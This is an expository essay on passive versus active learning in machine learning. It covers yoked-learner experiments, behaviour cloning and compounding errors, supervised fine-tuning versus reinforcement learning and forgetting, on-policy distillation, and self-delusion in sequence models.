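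Physical skill is probably the hardest case, because people often can't explain what they do. Someone who opens a tight jar adjusts her grip as the lid begins to slip, but written instructions rarely include how much to adjust. A video shows how her hand moves but not how hard it presses. Even with a complete record of the forces her hand applied, a robot with different fingers would need to apply different forces. It could learn a good deal from her example, but it would have to work out the final adjustments with its own hand. The head-camera studies don't show how much practice this would take, since they test only words.

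Developers may also run short of the text they already rely on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, gives a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on and allows for training on it more than once. The paper projects that models will use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 if data sets keep growing as they have, or earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means using more text than is most efficient for a model's size.

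DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion and a third of the low end of the range. If the largest data sets doubled every year from there, they would reach the central estimate in a little over three years. The estimate leaves out private messages, company records and anything that isn't text, so developers could still find more data. But much of that material is hard to obtain, and even plentiful data can be hard to learn from, as with head-camera video.

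Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models might keep improving by training on synthetic data they generate themselves, transferring what they learn from fields with more data, or learning more from each token. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton see the same shortage as a reason for models to learn from their own experience. Children manage with far less text, but researchers working on head-camera models and BabyLM have not yet reproduced this.

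## Does it matter who chose the data if the data are the same?

In principle, a learner can get as much from a complete record of someone else's experiments as from its own, as the brother could from his sister's notebook. Held and Hein's experiment with kittens is the classic test of whether real learners can use each other's experience this well.

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for about three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements pulled the other kitten along in a gondola, so both saw much the same scene go by, but only the walking kitten controlled it. The active kittens learned to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and to avoid a steep drop. The passive kittens did not, though they caught up after about two days of running free in the light.

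The two kittens did not have the same data, which weakens the common conclusion that a learner must act for itself. The active kitten got each new view together with the step that produced it, while its partner got only the view. The views may also have differed, since the carousel matched the kittens' positions but not the direction of their gaze. Hein later hypothesised that the development of all visually guided movement depends on eye movements.

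*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Marc-André Schulz, 2026) recounts a more general objection to yoked designs, which the psychologist Russell Church raised in 1964. The two animals in a pair differ, and one of them determines when events happen for both, so the events suit that animal better than its partner. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias.

### Two agents and one set of games

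When the learners are computer programs, both can receive all the data, including a record of the actions. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a machine version of the carousel, in which pairs of agents learned Atari video games. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward, $Q(s,a)$, will follow each action $a$ available in state $s$. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for an occasional random move.

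The active agent plays and stores its most recent million moves, along with the screens and rewards. Both agents train on the same batches of these moves in the same order. They have the same design and learning rule, and differ only in their networks' random starting weights. The passive agent plays only in tests and doesn't learn from those games.

Ostrovski and colleagues ran this experiment on 57 games. The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that its partner had learned from successfully. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than 75 per cent of states on average, even though the states came from the games on which both had trained. The passive agent kept up in a few easy games such as Pong, which has only three actions and where a bad action often does little harm.

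### Why the passive agent's mistakes survive

Suppose that in some position moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 6. The active agent has learned to go left, so nearly all the data from this position come from moving left, and both networks estimate the value of that move at about 10. Few of the data come from moving right, so each network extrapolates the value of that move from other positions, and their estimates differ because they started with different random weights.

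If the active agent's network overestimates the value of moving right at 11, the agent goes right, gets 6 and trains on the result. If the passive agent's network makes the same mistake, the agent goes right in every test, but its training data come from a partner that goes left. The shared data correct the active agent's mistakes, but the passive agent makes different ones. Yoked studies of children have a similar weakness.

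Several variations of the experiment support this explanation. When the active agent made more random moves, which provide evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid, the passive agent did better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, didn't help. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it wasn't just slow to learn.

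In the "forked" version, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the difference in starting points. They trained one agent until it played well, froze it, and trained a copy of it on the games it went on to play. The copy's play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. The frozen player rarely tried actions it considered inferior, so when training slightly changed the copy's estimates for those actions, the data did little to correct them. The copy declined more slowly when it trained on a fixed store of games from earlier in the original's training, which came from many successive versions of the player and so covered more of the alternatives.

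Researchers had often blamed this kind of failure on bootstrapping, which means using the network's own estimates as training targets. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ that earns reward $r$, training pushes the estimate towards

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}\bigl(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network. If the network overestimates an action in $s'$, the error raises its estimate for the move that led there, then for the move before that. Bootstrapping can therefore spread one bad guess through the whole game.

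Bootstrapping does not produce the bad guess, however. Ostrovski and colleagues calculated the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks, so both agents had the same target for every move. The passive agent no longer overestimated relative to the active agent, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. In the forked version, they also removed bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict the rewards that had actually followed each move. Its predictions became accurate for the moves in the data, but its play still collapsed.

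### How to close the gap

The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found a similar gap across 31 tasks, mostly with simulated robots. Their agents learn to predict their surroundings and practise inside those predictions. A passive agent generally recovered its performance after collecting a further 10 per cent of data for itself. It needed less than 6 per cent if it collected data only when its predictions had become much worse on its own path than on the stored data.

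An agent can also do without its own experience if another agent's experience is broad enough. Chen, Shi and colleagues had an active agent explore wherever its predictions were uncertain, and passive agents trained on its data generally did better than the exploring agent itself. But in two hard tasks, pure exploration wasted too much effort on irrelevant places, and data from an agent pursuing the task worked better. Passive agents did worse when they were trained on data from only the later, more expert half of an agent's training, because an expert seldom visits the places where a novice goes wrong.

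Ostrovski and colleagues closed most of the gap in another way, by training the passive agent to match the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active agent did not take. The passive agent still chose none of its training data, but the estimates gave it information about the alternatives. In some games the gap disappeared.

They conjecture that learning to act in this way is unstable on almost any fixed data unless something explicitly restrains it. That may be too pessimistic, since they acknowledge earlier work in which agents learned well from a record of an entire training run, with 200 million moves instead of the latest million. The evidence shows that narrow data are dangerous for a learner that will act differently from whoever collected them, and that acting for itself is an easy way for the learner to find out which data are missing.

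### Why language models are different

A language model in pretraining is less exposed to this problem. Its probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so raising the probability of the token in the text lowers the total for all the others. The Atari network has no such constraint, so training it on a move to the left can leave its estimate for a move to the right at any value. Two language models that start from different random weights and read the same corpus are also both tested on predicting more text of that kind, whereas an Atari agent's own decisions determine which positions it will meet.

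The comparison becomes closer when a language model writes a long answer or uses a computer, because its earlier output affects what it has to deal with next. Here developers can also choose between fine-tuning the model on others' answers and training it with RL on its own answers.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for training on demonstrations. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that could read text and images. In one task the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Before this training it chose the correct step in the test 80.8 per cent of the time. RL raised this to 91.8 per cent, and SFT lowered it to 1.3. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from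 four numbers, and the picture cards had different values in the test. RL raised the success rate from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, and SFT lowered it to 3.4.

These results are weaker evidence that it matters who wrote the answers than the paper's title suggests. The fine-tuned model's 1.3 per cent is worse than guessing among so few directions, so the model had probably gone on answering in compass points. That is a serious failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer navigate. The RL model also received a checker's comments and could revise its answers. It depended on others' data too, because Chu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on demonstrations to stabilise its output format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers matched or beat RL, and proposes narrowing the remaining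 gap by filtering the training data.

### What a model forgets

The evidence on forgetting is stronger. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how much accuracy they lost on others. The fine-tuned models learned from correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The RL models learned from their own answers using GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

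| Model and new task | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss elsewhere, fine-tuning | Gain, RL | Loss elsewhere, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
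| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement. Gentler fine-tuning reduced the forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter language model and a robot controller. Their explanation is that a new task usually has many correct answers, and RL reinforces the ones the model already tends to give. A demonstrator may give quite different answers, in which case the model has to change much more to imitate them.

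Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a network that must show whether a handwritten digit is even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. Suppose that, shown a 4, the network gives each even digit a probability of 18 per cent and each odd digit 2 per cent. RL can make it perfect by raising every even digit to 20 per cent. Training on demonstrations that label all even digits "0" forces it to put all the probability on 0. The divergence of the new distribution from the old, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is about 0.11 in the first case and 1.71 in the second. They prove that under idealised conditions, which real networks don't satisfy, RL converges on the perfect policy with the smallest such divergence.

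The best predictor of forgetting was the same divergence taken in the other direction and averaged over the prompts $x$ of the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiments and 71 per cent with language models.

If this is right, the author of the data matters only indirectly. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating which correct labels would change the digit network least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. Fine-tuning a fresh model on the answers of an RL-trained one matched RL. In both cases, the learner was passive and did no worse than a model trained with RL.

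Chen, Razin and colleagues doubt that divergence fully explains forgetting. In their experiments, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. A small Qwen model learning general knowledge diverged less when trained on its own earlier answers than when trained on a larger model's answers (3.0 against 9.2), but it forgot slightly more (14.0 points against 11.9).

That comparison also shows that a model's own answers can become outdated as it trains. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training began caused severe forgetting. When it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task about as well as it did from the larger model's answers, or better. The forked Atari agent also got worse while learning from an earlier version of itself, though for a different reason. The language-model experiments used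 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much forgetting would occur in larger models.

### When a model's own answers are not enough

In RL, a model often learns only whether its answer was right. Self-distillation adds a teacher's probabilities for each token, as in DeepSeek's on-policy distillation, but here the teacher is a second copy of the model with a demonstration or feedback in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and forgot much less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a version that gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO on a coding task.

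*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and the advantage of self-distillation did not last. After the first stage, self-distillation had raised the model's mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. By the end of the fourth, that score had fallen to 34.4, and the tool-use score was 9.9. When the teacher copy changed along with the student, scores fell almost to zero because each copy reinforced the other's errors. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. All these methods trained the model on its own current answers, so on-policy data are not enough without a reliable signal about which parts of those answers to keep.

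Marc-André Schulz separated the effect of the answers from that of the reward signal in a yoked experiment with copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Using identical copies avoids Church's objection about individual differences. In a simple game, each copy answered A or B twice. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copies with control later learned a new task faster. But passive copies trained only to imitate the answers of the copies with control, without the rewards, got most of the benefit. They gained 3.35 points over copies with no reward training, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control.

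In a second experiment, both twins trained on identical answers fixed in advance and received the same number of rewards. One twin's rewards always followed the same pair of answers, while the other's came at random. The first twin gained an average of 8.67 percentage points more on a new task across 16 pairs of twins, and was ahead in every pair. Choice cannot explain the difference, since neither twin chose its answers. Consistent rewards can explain it, though Schulz leaves open whether the model needs rewards at all or only training that keeps pushing it in one direction. Nobody has run this experiment on a large model or on anything more demanding than a button game.

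## Why do errors compound when a model trained on others' behaviour acts?

The passive Atari agents did badly in positions that their partners' games seldom covered. A learner that imitates an expert runs the same risk, because an expert rarely gets into the trouble a beginner does. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, researchers record what an expert saw and did, then train a model to predict the expert's action from the situation. For a self-driving car, each example might pair a camera image with the angle of the steering wheel. Pretraining is also behaviour cloning if the text so far counts as the situation and the next token as the writer's action.

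During training, a model's predictions don't affect what it sees next, but they do once it acts. If a model trained on recordings of careful drivers lets the car drift towards the kerb, the camera shows the road from an angle that those recordings hardly contain, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong and errors compound.

### What one mistake costs

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, and a task takes 100 steps. The chance of a flawless run is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. What the mistakes cost depends on what happens after them. If the policy recovers from each one at once, it spends an average of one step off course. If the first mistake is permanent, the policy is off course at step $t$ with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected number of steps off course is

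$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

(The two 37s match only because the number of steps happens to equal one divided by the error rate.) If the policy has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each step, it spends about eight steps off course.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of a task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the clone departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert meets. Over $T$ steps, the chance of departing at least once is at most $T\varepsilon$. Until then, the clone does exactly what the expert would have done. Afterwards it can lose at most $T$, if each step costs between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two gives

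$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert. With permanent mistakes and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a clone loses about 5 steps out of 100 but about 19 out of 200.

Errors do compound this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence where each output depends on the one before. The model always receives the correct previous output during training but receives its own in use, so a wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. A model with a 1 per cent error rate in training then makes about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

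### Letting the expert correct the learner

More demonstrations do not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. The track floats in space, and the program kept falling off, no less often as they collected more laps. The laps were all much alike, and few showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., a program they trained by imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

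Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The clone then plays, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them and repeats the process with that policy. On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In Mario, where a stage was about 4,200 units long, DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 on average, while the clone stopped improving well short of that.

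The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its guess for each letter to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Only one part of the program's input depended on its own earlier output, so its mistakes could have only a limited effect on later guesses.

DAgger's better guarantee depends on how easily the expert can repair a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For any policy that disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the policy itself reaches,

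$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Suppose the expert controls the whole run and then hands over one step at a time to the learner. Each handover adds at most $u$ to the loss, and only when the two disagree, so $T$ handovers add at most $uT\varepsilon$ on average. If a kart can steer back to the middle within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the race is. With $u = 1$, the learner loses about one step in the 100-step task. But if one wrong action ruins everything that follows, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

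Without such recoverability, even an expert who answers questions throughout may not help. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that in the worst case the loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ the number of runs from which the learner learns. This holds whether the learner only watches the expert or can act and ask for advice along the way. In a situation it has never met, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor what its own actions would lead to, and in the worst case a bad guess there is irreparable.

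DAgger also requires an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations that good play would have avoided. Its success is evidence that an imitator needs data from the situations its own behaviour leads to, but not that curiosity helps, because the policy driving the kart isn't trained to seek out the edge of the track to learn about it.

### When demonstrations are enough

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the case for interaction in their 2024 paper *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They studied cloning with the log loss, the same loss that developers use in pretraining, and a single policy for all steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost of imitation is at most on the order of

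$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{N}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. If every step can cost up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair. If the run simply passes or fails at the end, $R$ is 1 and the length makes no difference.

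A simplified version of the argument counts whole runs instead of steps. If a policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $q$ of runs, the chance that it matches all $N$ demonstrations is $(1-q)^N$. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 95 per cent confident that any policy that matches every demonstration departs from the expert in fewer than 1.7 per cent of runs. This bound is the same for runs of 100 steps or 10,000, because a policy has more chances to go wrong in a longer run, but a longer demonstration also has more steps where a bad policy could be caught.

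The guarantee therefore depends on the steps sharing their parameters. If the learner could choose separately from a million policies at each of 100 steps, there would be a million to the hundredth power possible combinations, and the same 1,000 demonstrations would guarantee nothing. The worst cases that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed let the expert use a different policy at each step, so the two results are compatible.

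Foster and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, interaction cannot improve on this guarantee. But their result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that training finds a policy that fits the demonstrations well, and neither is certain in practice. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. It almost certainly could not reproduce a human driver's behaviour, so it had to make some errors. DAgger helped by showing the controller how to act in the situations its errors led to.

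### Movements that are never exactly right

The log-loss result also depends on the learner being able to match the expert exactly most of the time. A model can pick the same token or chess move as an expert, but a robot choosing how hard to push will nearly always be slightly wrong. If its hand starts a hundredth of a millimetre off and the gap grows by 10 per cent at each step, it will be about 14 centimetres off after 100 steps.

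Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially in this way even when the task looks safe. In their examples, disturbances die out quickly if nobody controls the system and also die out under the expert's control, but the learner's policy can make them grow.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe in both but a poor imitation. Any smooth, predictable policy that imitates the demonstrations well will therefore destabilise one of the systems. In a simulation based on this idea, random pushes did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their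 errors did not accumulate.

The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline RL, if the learned policy is smooth, reacts to the current state and adds at most a fixed amount of randomness. When the system is unstable if left alone, like a broom balanced on a palm, no method can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary behaviour cloning works well if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states.

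Roboticists had already found remedies by trial and error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why two of them work. One is action chunking, in which the robot plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking again. This helps because repeated corrections amplify the errors. In a system that settles down by itself, small errors fade during each chunk. Zhang and colleagues proved that the robot's total error is then at most a constant multiple of its training error, however long the task. The robot must carry out the chunk to get this protection, so planning eight actions but looking again after the first is not enough.

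Chunking suits robot arms because a low-level controller usually keeps the hand near the position the policy asks for, which makes the system stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking performed very badly. The remedy in such cases is to change the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues randomly disturbed the expert's actions in some runs but recorded the actions the expert had intended, so the data showed how the expert recovers. With half the runs disturbed, the upper bound on the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task, if the system and policies are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances.

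Random nudges are enough because they push the system farthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most training data. In the simulations, adding them worked about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data in advance, without running the learner's policy. An imitator therefore needs examples of recovery from mistakes, but someone else can sometimes make enough of those mistakes for it.

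### Do language models go off course?

Text seems closer to Foster's setting than to the robot's. Tokens are discrete, the model uses the same parameters at every position, and developers train it with the log loss. But the model may be unable to represent the "expert", because people write using knowledge that is not on the page. That missing knowledge can also lead a model to misidentify what caused its own words. The theory therefore gives reason to hope that errors will not compound badly, but does not guarantee it.

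Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who proposed the controller for switching between ways of learning, has argued that they will. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

and LeCun concluded that models which write one token after another "are doomed" unless someone redesigns them. As Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates, the chance of success falls to a half after about 70 tokens if $e$ is 1 per cent, and after about 700 if it is 0.1 per cent.

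The algebra is right, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that no error is repaired. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). The assumption about repair matters more. A model that writes "7 times 8 is 54" and then corrects itself has made a mistake, but its final answer may still be right. If we count that answer as correct, $e$ becomes the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, which is much lower than the rate of all mistakes.

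Miranda proposes testing the formula against a model with two states, on course and off course, and some chance of getting back on course at each step, but reports no results. If a system goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps and has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each later step, it spends about 9 per cent of a very long task off course. With a 50 per cent chance of recovering, it spends about 2 per cent. Neither figure approaches 100 per cent as the task gets longer. An automatic check, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step, helps by signalling when the system should go back.

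Models do not always recover, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Long inputs alone also lowered accuracy, but larger models handled length better and were still just as vulnerable to their own past mistakes. One plausible explanation is that a text with several mistakes usually contains more, so a good predictor of text will produce more. Models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided the effect. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent therefore fails, because one mistake can either make the next more likely or prompt a correction.

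Results on long tasks are strong evidence against the prediction that compounding errors will make these models fail at such tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR (2026) reports that in its original data the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR estimates a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2 and, in early 2026, around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

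If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies that it makes a fatal error on only about one token in 144,000. Models probably pick the wrong word much more often than that, and most wrong words probably do no lasting harm. But METR's figures do not separate the progress that came from fewer mistakes from the progress that came from better recovery. They are also imprecise for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and its margins of error are very wide.

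These figures don't show that pure imitation works either, because the recent models in METR's series also went through RL. Testing LeCun's argument fairly as a claim about passive learning would require giving the same long tasks to base models.

### A teacher that marks the student's own work

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its specialist models, is close to DAgger for language models. If $p_\theta$ is the student, $p_T$ the teacher and $y$ the student's own answer to a prompt $x$, training minimises

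$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

A token adds nothing if both models give it the same probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 1 per cent, that token adds $\log 50$, about 3.9. As in DAgger, the learner's behaviour determines the situations and the expert shows what to do in them. Unlike DAgger, the usual version trains only on the student's latest answers.

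The Thinking Machines post that compared kinds of training to chess lessons quotes results from Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After fine-tuning on answers written by other models, a small Qwen3 model solved 55.0 per cent of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Further training with RL raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. The results show how much a model can gain from detailed feedback on its own answers, even after it has learned from other models' answers. They do not show that distillation takes less processor time overall to create a new ability, because the comparison leaves out the time spent training the teacher.

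Foster and his co-authors' proof that cloning with the log loss works well rests mainly on the assumption that the student can represent everything the teacher does. A small student of a larger teacher cannot, and neither could the simple kart controller, so the student could still gain a lot from training on its own answers. It has to be wrong somewhere, and this training concentrates its limited capacity on the situations it will actually meet.

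The method still depends on a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes. When a student's solution has gone wrong halfway through, a good teacher would give a high probability to words such as "wait, that can't be right". A teacher trained mostly on finished, correct solutions may instead give a higher probability to whatever most naturally continues the faulty solution, and the student will then learn to continue it too.

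## When does a model mistake its own actions for evidence?

An imitator can also go wrong on its first action, even in a situation it has seen thousands of times, if the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. In one game, a prize is in one of two closed boxes and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses this game to explain self-delusion, in which a sequence model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

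Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the player opens. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The model has no clue to $\theta$, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random, say box 1. To predict what is inside, it applies Bayes' rule to its own choice, just as it would to the expert's:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

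The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, like forcing a light on. The model picked the box without knowing $\theta$, so its choice says nothing about $\theta$, and $P(\theta \mid do(a))$ is still one half. The chance of finding the prize is therefore

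$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The two calculations differ only in whether they apply $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert picks a box, to a choice the expert didn't make.

### Perfect predictions, false conclusions

The model goes wrong because a hidden variable determined the expert's choice but not the model's. Its predictions are correct on the training data, since the expert in the recordings does open each box half the time, and the open box always contains the prize. The failure therefore differs from compounding errors, which start with a wrong prediction, and more recordings or a larger network would not change it. The guarantee that Foster and his co-authors proved for behaviour cloning doesn't apply, because it assumes that the learner can represent the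 expert's policy, which is impossible for a learner that can't see $\theta$.

The mistake can compound when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other four 25 per cent. The expert picked the best machine on 60 per cent of turns and each of the others on 10 per cent. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best has to learn from the payouts. The table shows how pulling machine 3 once changes the imitator's odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best.

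| Result of the pull | Own pull treated as an intervention | Own pull treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Odds multiply by 3 | Odds multiply by 18 |
| No payout | Odds fall to a third | Odds double |

The extra factor of six arises because the expert would pull machine 3 six times as often if it were the best. A deluded imitator therefore grows more confident that a machine is the best when it pulls it, even if the pull pays nothing. In one of three simulated runs, the imitator pulled machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns, collected five payouts in all and never tried the best machine. In another, it settled on a different wrong machine. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best machine on 14 of the last 15 turns across three runs.

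### How to correct the mistake

With a complete causal model of the game, the mistake can be corrected by leaving out the term $P(a \mid \theta)$ for the model's own actions. This isn't possible with a trained network, which gives only the probability of the next symbol after a given history. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a symbol the model generated as different from the same symbol arriving from outside. The network then has to learn both versions of each symbol, so three binary symbols have 64 possible histories instead of 8.

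Their training method, counterfactual teaching, needs an expert who knows $\theta$. In a version of the game where the player points to a box twice before opening it, the recorded expert points to the same box both times, so a clone repeats its own first guess. In counterfactual teaching, the model points to box 1, and the expert then shows where they would point next. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but its own first guess stays in the history. Over many games, when the model guesses box 1, the expert answers box 2 half the time, so the model learns that its guess carried no information.

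DAgger has the expert label the situations the learner encounters in much the same way, but for a different reason. Its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains however good the predictions are. Stored recordings cannot replace the expert. If the model points to box 1 and the recording shows the expert pointing to box 2, the rest of the recording no longer follows from what the model did. Switching to a recording in which the expert points to box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 in that game. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

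A model can also learn without an expert's help that its own actions may be wrong, if it sees their results. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, and the other five, which only the experts knew, varied. The experts never set a switch wrongly, so the network treated its own guesses as correct and overestimated the chance that the lock would open. They then trained the network on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The divergence between its predictions and the true results fell from 1.386 to 0.177. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the feedback taught the network that it was guessing but not what the five varying settings were.

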